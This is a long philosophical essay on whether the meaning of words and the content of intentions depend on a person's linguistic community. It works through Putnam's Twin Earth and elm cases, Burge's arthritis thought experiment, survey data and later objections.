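# Semantic externalism and whether a person's intentions depend on their linguistic community

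## The question and the ideas it rests on

Semantic externalism is the view that the meaning or reference of some words depends partly on facts outside the person who uses them. These facts may be physical, such as the chemical makeup of a substance, or social, such as how other people use the word. Philosophers developed the view for words in the 1970s and within a few years extended it to thoughts, including beliefs, wishes and intentions. If the extension is right, two people could be internally identical, down to the last molecule, and still want different things because the people around them use words differently.

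Suppose a client who cannot tell elms from beeches asks her gardener to plant an elm by the gate. She knows that both are big trees that lose their leaves in autumn, and whatever passes through her mind when she says "elm" would fit a beech just as well. If the gardener plants a beech, he seems to have made a mistake, even if she never notices. But nothing she knows about trees rules out a beech, so what made her request a request for an elm?

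The case adapts one from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he too could not tell an elm from a beech. The course notes *Putnam TwinEarth* (deRosset, 2024) quote the passage, in which Putnam held that "elm" still applied to the same trees when he used it as when anyone else did. On that view, what the client requested depends partly on other people, those who can tell the trees apart. A skeptic could answer that the request was vaguer than it sounded, because the client wanted a large leafy tree and "elm" was the word that came to her, so the beech will do.

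### Content and what it depends on

The content of a thought, wish or intention is what it is about, as given by the "that" or "to" clause in a report of it. If the gardener intends to plant an elm, the words "to plant an elm" give the content of his intention. Different kinds of mental state can have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining.

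The satisfaction conditions of a wish or intention are what would have to happen for it to be fulfilled. For the client's wish, an elm has to end up in the ground by the gate. If some event would fulfill one person's intention but not another's, the two intentions differ in content. Satisfaction conditions are a useful test for such differences because one can ask which tree would do without first settling what is going on in the client's head. The test can't establish that two wishes have the same content, though. At least on some views of content, a person who has never connected water with its formula might want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, although the same glass would satisfy both wishes.

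A word's extension is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "elm" is all the elms. Cohen (2008), in the lecture notes *Putnam*, divides the traditional conception of meaning into two assumptions: that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they seem to imply that two speakers in the same psychological state must be using their words for the same things. The client's case is hard to reconcile with this, because her grasp of "elm" differs from her grasp of "beech" in little besides the sound of the word, yet the two words have different extensions. Putnam argued that no notion of meaning can satisfy both assumptions.

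Internalism, also called individualism, is the view that content depends only on the thinker's internal states. Philosophers usually put this in terms of supervenience. One thing supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. For example, the average height of a fixed group of pupils supervenes on their individual heights, because the average cannot change unless some pupil's height does. Internalists hold that what a person intends supervenes on that person's internal states. Externalists about content deny this. They hold that two people with no internal difference could have beliefs or intentions that differ in content. Since the disagreement is about what is possible, a single coherent case of such a pair would refute internalism, which is why so much of the literature consists of stories about duplicates.

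Wide content depends on the thinker's surroundings, while narrow content is the same for any two internally identical thinkers. Some philosophers think a single thought has both. Jerry Fodor, for example, treated narrow content as a rule that determines a thought's wide content from the thinker's surroundings.

Externalism is controversial for mental states like the client's original wish, which concerned a kind of tree, involved no particular specimen, and could exist whether or not anyone fulfilled it. Other states are less useful as test cases. Knowledge depends on the outside world simply because nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. Externalism is also fairly easy to defend for thoughts about a particular object. If the client points at a sapling in the nursery and says "plant that one", her intention is about that sapling, and she could not have had it if the sapling did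 not exist.

It is also hard to define what counts as internal. The usual answer is the physical properties of the body and brain that do not depend on anything outside them. Katalin Farkas points out that this definition excludes internalists who think the mind is not physical, which is awkward because people often cite Descartes as the model internalist. Brie Gertler goes further, arguing that no definition classifies the familiar views correctly and that philosophers should drop the question for better-defined ones. The difficulty matters less for the client and the gardener, because how botanists use the word "elm" is external to the client on any reasonable definition.

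### Cause, practice and content

The claim that a person's intentions depend on their linguistic community can mean at least three things, and people who accept it in one sense sometimes think they have accepted it in another.

The community may cause the client's intention. Perhaps she wants an elm because every other house on the street has one. Internalists can accept this, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. Radiation can cause cancer, but having cancer is still an internal physical condition, and the same growth with a different history would be cancer too. A mosquito bite, however, has to be made by a mosquito, so a surgeon could make a mark identical to a bite and it would not be one. If intentions are like cancers, the client's brain state determines what she intends, even if her neighbors helped cause that state. If they are like mosquito bites, facts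 about her surroundings are part of what makes her intention the intention it is.

The community may instead supply a practice that the intention needs. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point in section 337 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he described an intention as "embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions". He observed that he could not have intended to play chess if the game did not exist. He was discussing whether a speaker already has a whole sentence in mind when starting to say it. He answered that, so far as speakers do intend a sentence in advance, they can do so because they can speak the language. In section 338 he added that even wanting to say something requires mastery of a language.

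Internalists can accept much of this. Knowledge of the rules of chess and mastery of a language are arguably internal to a person. Other people had to keep the practice going for anyone to learn it, but an internalist can say that two players who have learned exactly the same rules, and are otherwise the same inside, intend to play the same game. On this view, the community affects players' intentions only through what each player has learned. Chess also suits the internalist better than the elm case does, because an ordinary player knows the rules and doesn't need experts to fill a gap in that knowledge.

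How far internalists can agree with Wittgenstein depends on how they read his remark. If a freak accident produced an exact duplicate of a chess player in a world where nobody had ever played chess, the duplicate and the player would be the same inside. Internalists therefore have to reject the remark if it implies that the duplicate cannot intend to play chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* gives some support to this stronger reading. It places Wittgenstein among the forerunners of externalism because he denied that meaning something by a sign consists in an inner state or process. Donald Davidson later defended the broader claim that no creature could think at all without interacting causally with a second creature and an environment the two share. This condition on having any thoughts would not by itself settle whether the client is thinking of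 elms or of beeches.

The remaining, disputed possibility is that the community fixes the content of the intention. We can isolate it by imagining a second client, an exact duplicate of the first, who lives where everyone from botanists to nursery workers uses "elm" to mean beech. She makes the same request in the same words. If she wants a beech, common usage must be the reason, because nothing else differs between the two women. Social externalism is the view that the content of some thoughts depends on how the thinker's community uses words. Tyler Burge is its best-known defender, and his main example is a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis".

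An internalist has to hold that the two clients want the same thing, but can accept that the words of their requests apply to different trees. So a case that establishes semantic externalism, which is about words, does not establish anything about intentions without further argument.

### An argument in four steps

Suppose that social externalism is true of intentions. It can then look as if anyone who wants to serve another person must first understand that person's whole linguistic community. The reasoning goes like this:

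1. How a community uses words partly fixes what a person in it intends.
2. To do what someone intends, one must know what they intend.
3. To know a content, one must model whatever fixes it.
4. So to do what someone intends, one must model that person's linguistic community.

Step 4 follows from the other three. Step 2 needs a small correction, since a gardener who grabbed a sapling at random might plant an elm by luck, but it is plausible enough for anyone who is supposed to get things right reliably. The dispute is over steps 1 and 3.

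Internalists reject step 1 outright, while externalists disagree about how much it covers. Burge thinks his arguments apply to any notion of public objects, properties or events that people typically know about through experience, which would include most of what people ask for. Others, following Brian Loar, suggest that the arguments apply only to concepts that involve deference, where a speaker relies on other people's usage or knowledge to settle what the speaker's own word applies to. Some thoughts do seem independent of the community's usage. It is hard to imagine a person's duplicate failing to believe that something exists merely because the duplicate's neighbors use "exist" a little differently. So step 1 may well hold for "elm" but not for many other words.

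Step 3 does not follow from step 1, even if step 1 is true without exception, because step 1 is about what makes an intention the one it is, while step 3 is about what somebody has to represent to know it. People often know what a thing is without representing what makes it that thing. For example, a coin is a euro because of how a mint produced it and under what authority, yet a cashier can know that it is a euro while knowing nothing about how mints work.

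Philosophers have debated a claim similar to step 3 about people's knowledge of their own thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes a thought experiment by Paul Boghossian in which people move, without noticing, to a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes and is called "water". If externalism is true, the content of their "water" thoughts could change, and they would be unable to tell by reflection which content they had. Burge replied that people can know what they are thinking without knowing the conditions that determine it, as long as those conditions in fact hold. Max de Gaynesford and others object that one is not entitled to assume the conditions hold in a case like Boghossian's.

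If Burge is right, step 3 is false as a general principle. But his reply depends on a special feature of self-knowledge, which is that when I reflect on my own thought, that thought determines the content of the reflection. The gardener's beliefs about the client lack this feature, so he could believe she wants a beech and be mistaken. Whether he needs a model of the community to avoid that mistake therefore requires a separate argument.

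### Where professional philosophers stand

In surveys of philosophers, externalism has a clear lead but falls well short of unanimous support. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer goes further in the *New Statesman*, where she describes how Putnam's work changed the discipline and says, "We're all externalists now." *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) reports the first PhilPapers survey, which 931 faculty members from 99 leading, mostly English-speaking departments completed in late 2009. One of its thirty questions was "Mental content: internalism or externalism?" A second survey in 2020 drew on a much broader population, and PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the answers of the 1,514 philosophers who took up this question. The table counts only those who accepted or leaned toward a single view.

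| Survey | Externalism | Internalism | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 51.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| 2020, all respondents | 53.8% | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| 2020, departments comparable to 2009 | 50.2% | 18.2% | 31.6% |

The 2020 figures for all respondents rise to 58.1% for externalism and 26.4% for internalism when they include people who endorsed both views. The first two rows are a poor guide to change over time, because the populations differ and the 2009 "other" column includes people who skipped the question or did not know the issue. A fairer comparison, between the first and last rows, shows almost no change in eleven years.

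Among philosophers who picked a side in 2009, about 72% picked externalism. In a companion survey, philosophers guessed on average that the figure would be about 63%. Of the specialists in the relevant areas, 24% declined to choose between the two options, for instance by accepting an intermediate view or calling the question too unclear to answer. Bourget and Chalmers, who reported this figure, take high rates of this kind as a sign that the debate could use finer distinctions.

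The survey question doesn't distinguish physical from social externalism, which matters a great deal for step 1. A philosopher could answer "externalism" solely because of cases like water, where the chemistry of the surroundings determines what the word means, and still deny that other people's usage fixes what anyone intends. The figures are therefore a rough upper limit on support for social externalism among these respondents, and the true level could be much lower.

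## Elms, beeches and gold, and the experts who tell them apart

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam (1975) used the elm example and two others to attack the two assumptions behind the traditional conception of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that meaning determines extension.

The converse of the second assumption is false. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings. Philosophers took it for granted that words with the same meaning must have the same extension, and Putnam complained that none of them had ever argued for this.

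He used "psychological state" to mean a state that a person could be in even if nobody else existed. Jealousy in the everyday sense doesn't qualify, because a man can't be jealous of his neighbor unless he has a neighbor. If two speakers could be in the same psychological state in this restricted sense while their words applied to different things, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

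### Three pairs of speakers

In Putnam's first pair, Oscar lives on Earth and his counterpart lives on Twin Earth, an imaginary planet almost exactly like ours, where people also speak English. The one important difference is that the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H2O. In ordinary conditions, nobody could tell it from water by looking at it or drinking it. The example is set in 1750, before chemists on either planet could analyze the two liquids. Oscar and his counterpart have the same feelings and inner monologue. Even so, Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his counterpart's applied to XYZ, just as their descendants' words did in 1950.

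Putnam argued that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff people around them mostly call "water". Finding out whether something is the same liquid may take any amount of research. On this view, the extension of "water" in 1750 depended on chemistry that nobody yet knew, and an English speaker at the time who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could detect.

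According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach objected in a 1976 paper that pointing at samples could not have singled out H2O before modern chemistry, and that Putnam had simply stipulated that "water" meant the same then as now. D. H. Mellor added that people choose samples to fit what they already know about a kind, so the samples can't constrain usage. Externalists have since relied less on naming by pointing. A smaller problem is that human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two Oscars could not be exact duplicates.

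The second pair avoids these difficulties. Putnam supposed that only an expert could tell aluminum pans from molybdenum ones, that molybdenum was as common on Twin Earth as aluminum is here, and that the two words had swapped meanings there. Two speakers who know nothing about metals could then be in the same psychological state when they say "aluminum", although one is talking about aluminum and the other about molybdenum. This example doesn't depend on later scientific discoveries, because a metallurgist from either planet could easily tell the metals apart.

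Putnam could not actually tell elms from beeches. A defender of the traditional view might look for some small psychological difference between his two concepts, such as the sound of each word. Putnam replied by imagining a Twin Earth where the two words are switched and where he has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The duplicate has the same associations with "elm" as Putnam, but his word applies to beeches. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

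All three pairs count against the combined assumptions, but only the aluminum and elm pairs support a social factor. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, so expert knowledge did not make the Oscars' words differ. Putnam attributed the difference to the nature of the local liquid. (He remarked that one could treat later chemists as the experts, in a division of labor across time, but he did not develop the idea.) In the aluminum and elm cases, some speakers can tell the difference and the others rely on them. Someone could therefore accept Putnam's verdict about water in 1750 and still deny that the meaning of anyone's words depends on what other people know.

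### The division of linguistic labor

Putnam explained the social factor with the example of gold. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others of selling them, and others of telling whether something is really gold. The wearers generally care whether their rings are gold, but they don't need to be able to test them as long as they can consult someone who can. Likewise, everyone to whom gold matters has to acquire the word "gold", but most never acquire a method of recognizing the metal. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. The community as a whole has the knowledge that philosophers had expected each speaker to have, but that knowledge is spread unevenly among its members.

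Putnam proposed, as a hypothesis for sociolinguists to investigate, that every linguistic community has at least some words whose criteria are known to only some of the people who acquire them. Everyone else's use of these words depends on structured cooperation with the people who know the criteria. Putnam didn't know whether the hypothesis would hold in very simple societies. He compared many words to steamships, which need a crew, and thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone.

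The hypothesis covers only some words. Putnam conceded that "chair" shows no division of linguistic labor, and that "water" showed none until chemistry gave a few speakers a way to distinguish water from liquids that resemble it. "Gold" would show none if everyone who used the word could test the metal. This limits step 1 of the four-step argument, at least as far as experts are concerned, because a client who wants a chair by the gate depends on them far less than one who wants an elm. The client who wants a chair might still depend on the physical facts. Putnam thought the extensions of artifact words also depend on what the local objects are really like, and he discussed a case in which pencils turn out to be living organisms.

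Speakers can't leave everything to the experts, either. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word "tiger". English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches. Putnam thought this could easily have been different, and he imagined a people who would say that someone knows their word for elms only if he can recognize one. The gardener's client meets the English standard because she knows that an elm is a big tree that loses its leaves. If she thought an elm was a kind of fountain, it would be much harder to say that she had asked for an elm.

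### The parts of a word's meaning

Putnam proposed replacing the traditional conception by describing a word's meaning with a list of at least four components. The table shows his own entries for "water" on Earth, the corresponding entries for Twin Earth, and the scheme applied to the client's word.

| Component | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth | "Elm" as the client uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
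| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete | the same | count noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid | the same | natural kind, tree |
| Stereotype | colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | the same | big, loses its leaves in autumn |
| Extension | H2O, give or take impurities | XYZ | elms |

Semantic markers are broad categories that speakers would find very hard to give up. A stereotype is the conventional idea of a kind of thing. A community expects its speakers to have this idea, but it need not be true of every member of the kind. For example, the stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, although an albino tiger may have none.

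Only the first three components describe what an individual speaker knows, so writing "H2O" in the table as the fourth, the extension, doesn't credit anyone with knowledge of chemistry. Because the extension is part of the meaning, words with different extensions automatically differ in meaning. Putnam thus kept the second assumption and gave up the first. He understood David Lewis to have done the reverse, leaving the extension out of the meaning so that meaning could remain a psychological matter. Putnam thought this had the paradoxical result that "elm" and "beech" mean the same but apply to different trees. The choice between the two schemes is partly about what to count as part of the meaning, since on either one nothing in the client's head determines which trees her word applies to.

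### From what she says to what she wants

So far the argument is about the meanings of words, not anyone's wishes. In 1975 Putnam even listed thoughts among the ways the two Oscars could be exact duplicates. He later recalled, in a passage that appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 06*, that he had been unsure what his claim about meanings implied for the mind. Colin McGinn criticized him in 1977 for not extending the claim to beliefs and similar states. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, agreed with the criticism but thought McGinn's own argument established too little.

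Burge's reason was that two people's thoughts can concern different objects without differing in content. Suppose Alfred believes of a sound apple that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with an identical-looking rotten one, his belief would have been false, but he would have been thinking the same thing about a different apple. According to Burge, McGinn's argument showed only that the thoughts of people on Earth and Twin Earth concern different things in this way. Putnam had made it easy to conclude no more than this, because he held that "water" contains a hidden element like the word "here", so that water is whatever is the same liquid as the water around here. Two people who think "I have a headache" arguably think the same thing about different people, and the two Oscars may likewise think the same thing about different liquids.

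Burge replied that "water" does not work like "here". If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here", an English speaker who traveled to Twin Earth and called XYZ "water" would be right, because "here" would refer to Twin Earth. But Putnam himself held that the traveler would be wrong.

In Burge's version of the story, Adam on Earth hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart utters the same words but, Burge argued, hopes for something else, which we can call "twater". Burge moved the story from 1750 to a time when scientists on each planet know the formula of their own liquid, but Adam and his counterpart do not. Readers can then attribute the difference between the two hopes to differences in what other people do and think. Burge said the argument would work equally well with "aluminum", "elm" or "mackerel".

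Burge offered two reasons for thinking that the hopes differ. The counterpart has never come across water, or met anyone who has, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. And if he did have beliefs about water, many of them would be false while Adam's were true, even though the two men deal with their surroundings equally well. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, finds both reasons weak. The first relies on a theory of how people acquire concepts, which Burge did not supply. The second is weak because a false belief can be as useful as a true one. If a man wrongly thinks there is water nearby and the liquid is actually XYZ, he can drink it just as well.

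Dierig defends the same conclusion by appeal to translation. If a person sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence, we can report the belief by translating the sentence, and a correct translation must preserve truth. When the counterpart says "There is water within one kilometer", he speaks truly because his word applies to XYZ. The English sentence would be false there, so it can't be the right translation, and his assent gives no reason to say he believes there is water nearby.

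This leaves a gap, because the counterpart might believe both that there is twater nearby and, without being able to express it, that there is water nearby. If Adam also had both beliefs, internalism would survive. An internalist could try to justify the extra beliefs with the principle that anyone who believes something using one concept also believes it using any other concept they associate with the same images and ways of recognizing things. Dierig replies that anyone like Putnam who believes that a tree is an elm would then also have to believe that it is a beech, which is absurd, since such people know that elms and beeches are different kinds of tree. A subtler principle, based on all the connections between one concept and others, avoids this problem, but Dierig argues that it doesn't justify the extra beliefs on Twin Earth.

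I find this the better argument, though Dierig acknowledges that it assumes several premises, including that XYZ is not water and that causal chains determine what "water" applies to. Putnam came to accept Burge's view, writing in 1996, "I have come to believe that he is right" (quoted in Miščević 2016, *In Defense of the Twin Earth*).

The same reasoning applies to the client. If the externalists are right, only an elm would satisfy her intention, even if she would be happy with a beech. Her duplicate's neighbors use "elm" to mean beech, so on the same view only a beech would satisfy the duplicate's intention.

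The client's own reaction to being corrected would be some evidence of what she intended. Dierig points out that if he called a tree an elm and an honest expert told him it was a beech, he would accept that he had been wrong, which suggests that his word "elm" never covered beeches. If the client would say "then that's not what I asked for", she seems to have wanted an elm all along. If she would shrug, she may have wanted only a large tree, as the skeptic suspected. But a shrug is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often stop caring about something they did ask for.

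Burge thought that a person who had interacted with water and held a few true beliefs about it could probably have the concept of water without any other speakers. The client's contact with elms is less likely to be enough. She has presumably walked past many elms, but also many beeches, and little besides other people's usage connects her word with one rather than the other. The gardener may need no theory of that usage, because if he can recognize elms, he is one of the people she was relying on.

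### Disputed samples, jade and XYZ

Putnam's discussion of ancient gold suggests that the client's intention has definite satisfaction conditions even if two botanists disagree about whether a sapling is an elm. It also suggests that these conditions don't change whenever expert opinion does. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that a modern laboratory could distinguish from gold but Archimedes could not. In Putnam's view, the Greek word for gold never applied to this metal, so Archimedes would have been mistaken in calling it gold. Experiments might have persuaded him, for example if the metal had separated into two others when melted. Experts help connect everyone's word with a kind of thing, but they can be wrong about what belongs to the kind. At most one of the botanists is right about the sapling, and the client wants an elm regardless of which one is right.

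That reply works when the experts disagree about a fact, but less well when they know all the relevant facts and disagree about how to classify them. Putnam counted two samples as the same liquid if they agreed in important physical properties, and he admitted that what is important depends on people's interests. Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* that experts sometimes decide what a word covers when we imagine that they discover it. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of whether birds will count as a kind of dinosaur. LaPorte also denies that anyone discovered that heavy water is water, although *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) raises a difficulty for his account. If the experts have yet to make such a decision, an externalist should probably say that the client's intention is equally indefinite, so that there is no fact yet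 about whether a borderline tree satisfies it. Putnam could accept this, since he regarded sharp extensions as a severe idealization even for "tree".

Jade is the best-known real example of a word that covers two substances. It applies to nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron, and to jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminum. Putnam used the example to show that the things a word applies to don't always share a single hidden structure. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he said, there would have been two kinds of water.

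LaPorte thinks Putnam got the history wrong. According to Metapsychology's review of the same book, the Chinese word applied only to nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite turned up. The blog post *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009) adds, in its summary of LaPorte, that a large shipment of jadeite reached China near the end of the 18th century. People there could tell by the feel that the stone was different and called it "new jade", but they treated it much like the old. This is awkward for Putnam because, if the hidden structure of local samples had determined what the word applied to, jadeite should have turned out not to be jade, just as XYZ turned out not to be water.

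An externalist can reply that the word "jade" changed its extension when people began to use it for both stones. LaPorte holds instead that its earlier meaning left open whether jadeite counted. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, rejects LaPorte's account and argues that "jade" still names a natural kind, though a common kind rather than a scientific one. On any of these accounts, if a buyer who can't tell the stones apart wants jade, whether a jadeite carving satisfies that wish depends on how other people have come to use the word, and chemistry alone can't settle it.

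The remaining objection is that XYZ might be water after all. Many people feel that anything that looks, tastes and behaves like water is water, whatever its formula. Miščević complains that Putnam's wording prompts readers to agree with him, because it describes Twin Earth's oceans as containing XYZ "and not water" before they can judge for themselves. *Externalism without Essentialism* makes the related point that Putnam's concession about interests leaves him without a general notion of "same substance" to support his verdict that XYZ is not water, and treats this as one of two main problems with the Twin Earth case.

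Externalists usually reply, as Baker (2005) does, that physical kinds are defined by what they are made of. Burge called this obvious and declined to argue for it, but he noted that anyone who says XYZ is water must say similar things about aluminum and helium, which he found completely implausible. Putnam allowed that people may sometimes call XYZ "water" when they use it as water, but he denied that this is the word's main sense. I don't think these replies would persuade someone with a firm opposing intuition. The elm case doesn't need them, though, because hardly anyone thinks a beech is a kind of elm, and the client herself knows they are different trees.

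Peter Unger, as Miščević recounts his objection, questions whether these differences in thought matter. Suppose a chemist like Lavoisier is about to discover the composition of water, his twin is about to discover the composition of XYZ, and someone instantly switches them. Each carries on with his work, and the twin finds out what earthly water consists of, even though externalists say he has never had a thought about water. So he seems not to have needed the ability to think of water in particular. Burge answered a similar complaint by saying that besides explaining individual behavior, we also describe people's thoughts to judge whether their beliefs are true and whether they have succeeded in what they set out to do. The two clients would behave alike in either garden, so someone who only wanted to predict their next move could ignore the difference between their wishes, but the gardener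 has to know it to choose the right tree.

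## Arthritis in the thigh and the role of common usage

Unlike Putnam's examples, which started with words, Burge's best-known example starts with a person's thoughts. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) imagined a patient who misunderstands an ordinary medical word, and argued that what the patient believes depends on how other people use the word.

### The patient and his counterpart

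The thought experiment has three steps. In the first, a rational, intelligent patient who speaks English competently has had arthritis for years. He knows a good deal about it, for example that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. But he also thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor about this fear. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, as he could have found in any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

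The second step keeps the patient the same and changes the people around him. From birth until the moment he reports his fear, he has the same physical history, the same pains and the same words going through his head. In both versions he learned the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody encouraged or discouraged his habit of applying it to limbs. In the second version, however, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for a wider class of rheumatoid ailments, including some outside the joints. Philosophers often call this wider class "tharthritis". Burge described what stays the same in terms of physics, behavior and sensation, to avoid assuming that the patient has the same thoughts in both versions.

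The third step interprets the second. According to Burge, the second patient has no thoughts about arthritis. His community's word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, he has no other word for it, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tharthritis, whereas the first patient expresses a false belief about arthritis. The two men are the same internally, so their beliefs must differ because other people use the word differently. The doctor's correction doesn't create the difference either, since Burge noted that the patient could have died right after voicing his fear.

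This last step is not a deduction. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, defends Burge but acknowledges that internalists can interpret the second community in other ways without contradicting themselves. She thinks they would then have to reinterpret too much of what people ordinarily say. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on how good the alternative interpretations are.

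### What each patient wants

Burge's patient has beliefs and a fear, but the reasoning should apply equally to intentions, since people use the same words to report the contents of all three. Suppose each patient intends to get the arthritis in his thigh treated. If Burge is right, nothing could fulfill the first patient's intention, because arthritis can't occur in the thigh, but treatment for the thigh would fulfill the second patient's, provided his ailment belongs to the wider class.

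That sounds wrong at first, because if a doctor cured the first patient's thigh, most people would say that the patient had got what he wanted. One explanation is that he also had a simpler intention, shared with his counterpart, to get rid of the pain in his thigh. Another is that he was using "the arthritis in my thigh" just to pick out the ailment, much as the gardener's client might say "that elm" while pointing at a beech sapling.

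A hope that doesn't rest on the patient's mistake is a better test. Suppose each man hopes his daughter will never get arthritis. Years later, each daughter develops a rheumatoid ailment in a thigh muscle, but her joints stay healthy. On Burge's view, the first father's hope has not been disappointed, but the second father's has.

| What he wants, in his own words | What would fulfill it in the first community | What would fulfill it in the second |
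|---|---|---|
| "to get the arthritis in my thigh treated" | nothing | treatment for the ailment in his thigh |
| "that my daughter never gets arthritis" | her never having that disease of the joints | her never having any ailment in the wider class |
| "to get rid of this pain in my thigh" | relief of the pain | relief of the pain |

### Why the argument covers more than Putnam's

Unlike Putnam's examples, the arthritis case doesn't depend on hidden chemistry or on two natural kinds that look alike to most people. Both communities could have exactly the same diseases and know the same facts about them, but use the word "arthritis" for different groups of those diseases, without either being mistaken. So the objection that XYZ might be water after all has no counterpart here.

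In *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, Wikforss concludes that social externalism differs considerably from physical externalism. Social externalism makes a word's meaning depend on the practice of experts, so it is compatible with the traditional idea that meaning depends on what speakers know and think, as long as those speakers are well-informed. She thinks social externalism is novel mainly in its account of what makes a speaker competent. On this account, someone can use a word with its standard meaning, and think the corresponding thoughts, while understanding that meaning rather poorly.

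The argument applies to many other words. Burge described similar cases with "sofa", "brisket" and "contract". People can easily misunderstand such words. They might think that a very wide armchair is a sofa, that only cattle have briskets, or that a contract has to be in writing. "Sofa" seems to be the same sort of word as "chair", which Putnam had exempted from the division of linguistic labor. But if a customer who thinks that wide armchairs are sofas orders a sofa, Burge's reasoning implies that a wide armchair would not fulfill her order, even if she were happy with it.

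This makes step 1 of the four-step argument, the claim that a community's usage partly fixes what its members intend, more plausible for everyday requests. The claim requires that the person placing the order can get the word somewhat wrong and still mean by it what everyone else means, but it no longer requires specialists to defer to.

### Incomplete understanding

Burge said the key to his thought experiment is that the patient can have a belief about arthritis without fully understanding what arthritis is. An ordinary factual error, such as thinking the disease had reached his left ankle when it hadn't, would not be enough for the experiment.

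A person can misunderstand a concept and still think with it, but only up to a point. Burge's example is a speaker who believes that an orangutan is a kind of fruit drink. If this man says that he had orangutan for breakfast, it would be misleading to report that he thinks he consumed an ape. He presumably has a belief about a fruit drink and the wrong word for it. Burge thought that milder errors don't require reinterpreting the speaker in this way, and that cases of milder error "appear to be legion".

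Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have a concept while even mildly misunderstanding it. In *Thoughts Without Masters*, Greenberg (2010) argues that resistance to this idea stems from an assumption behind most theories of content, which he calls the achievement view. For example, on this view a person's thought involves the concept of safety because the person has a certain ability or disposition associated with safety, such as a disposition to make the right inferences about it. So someone who lacks that ability or disposition can't have the thought, although most theorists who hold this view make an exception for people who defer to others.

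Greenberg proposes instead that having a thought about safety means being answerable to a standard. People can be answerable to standards they cannot meet, as a novice chess player is answerable to the castling rules before learning them properly. This would explain how the patient can be wrong about arthritis rather than merely have an idea of his own. It also makes deference less important, because a whole community could be answerable to a standard that none of its members has mastered. Greenberg argues that people do sometimes think with concepts that nobody fully grasps.

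Others accept Burge's verdict about the patient but deny that much follows from it about anyone else. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, asks readers to imagine Arthur, a doctor who studies joint diseases and has worked out the concept of arthritis by himself, before his language has a word for it. Arthur can surely believe that arthritis is painful, and his belief does not depend on how his neighbors talk. McKinsey concludes that, at most, there are two ways to have a belief about arthritis. One is to understand the concept fully, and the other is to understand it badly while belonging to a community that has a word for it.

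Burge tried to extend his argument to people who understand the concept by reversing it. He began with a man who correctly understands "arthritis" and believes that he has it. He then imagined the same man in the community with the wider usage, where he is surprised when a doctor says that he has "arthritis" in his thigh. Burge said that the doctor and patient in that community would be using a concept other than arthritis.

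McKinsey finds this absurd. Suppose that rheumatologists vote one evening to apply "arthritis" to every rheumatoid ailment, and that everyone hears the news except one man, who is asleep. He can't have lost the concept of arthritis, and all his beliefs about it, when he wakes up. This example differs somewhat from Burge's, in which everyone the man learned the word from had always used it in the broader sense. An externalist could agree that the sleeper keeps his concept and beliefs, because he learned the word from people who used it the old way.

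Even so, it is hard to see why a man with a clear idea of inflamed joints couldn't think about them just because his neighbors use a word differently. McKinsey seems right that common usage matters most when a person's own understanding is incomplete. Someone who orders a sofa but can't tell sofas from wide armchairs depends on it a lot, while a furniture maker placing the same order may depend on it very little.

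### Four other descriptions of the patient

Burge considered and rejected four ways of redescribing the patient so that he would not have a false belief involving the ordinary concept of arthritis.

On one of these redescriptions, the patient has a belief about arthritis only in the way a person can have a belief about a particular object. He refers to the disease without using the concept of arthritis to think of it. McKinsey defends this redescription, suggesting that the patient thinks of arthritis as whatever doctors mean by "arthritis" and believes he has that condition in his thigh. In the second community, the same description picks out a different condition, so different reports are true of the two men.

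McKinsey supports this with another story about Arthur, who tells a hypochondriac friend about the unnamed joint condition he is studying. The friend replies that he bets he has it in his thigh. It seems correct to say that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, even though he doesn't understand the concept and his language has no word for it, so his community's usage can't make this belief report true.

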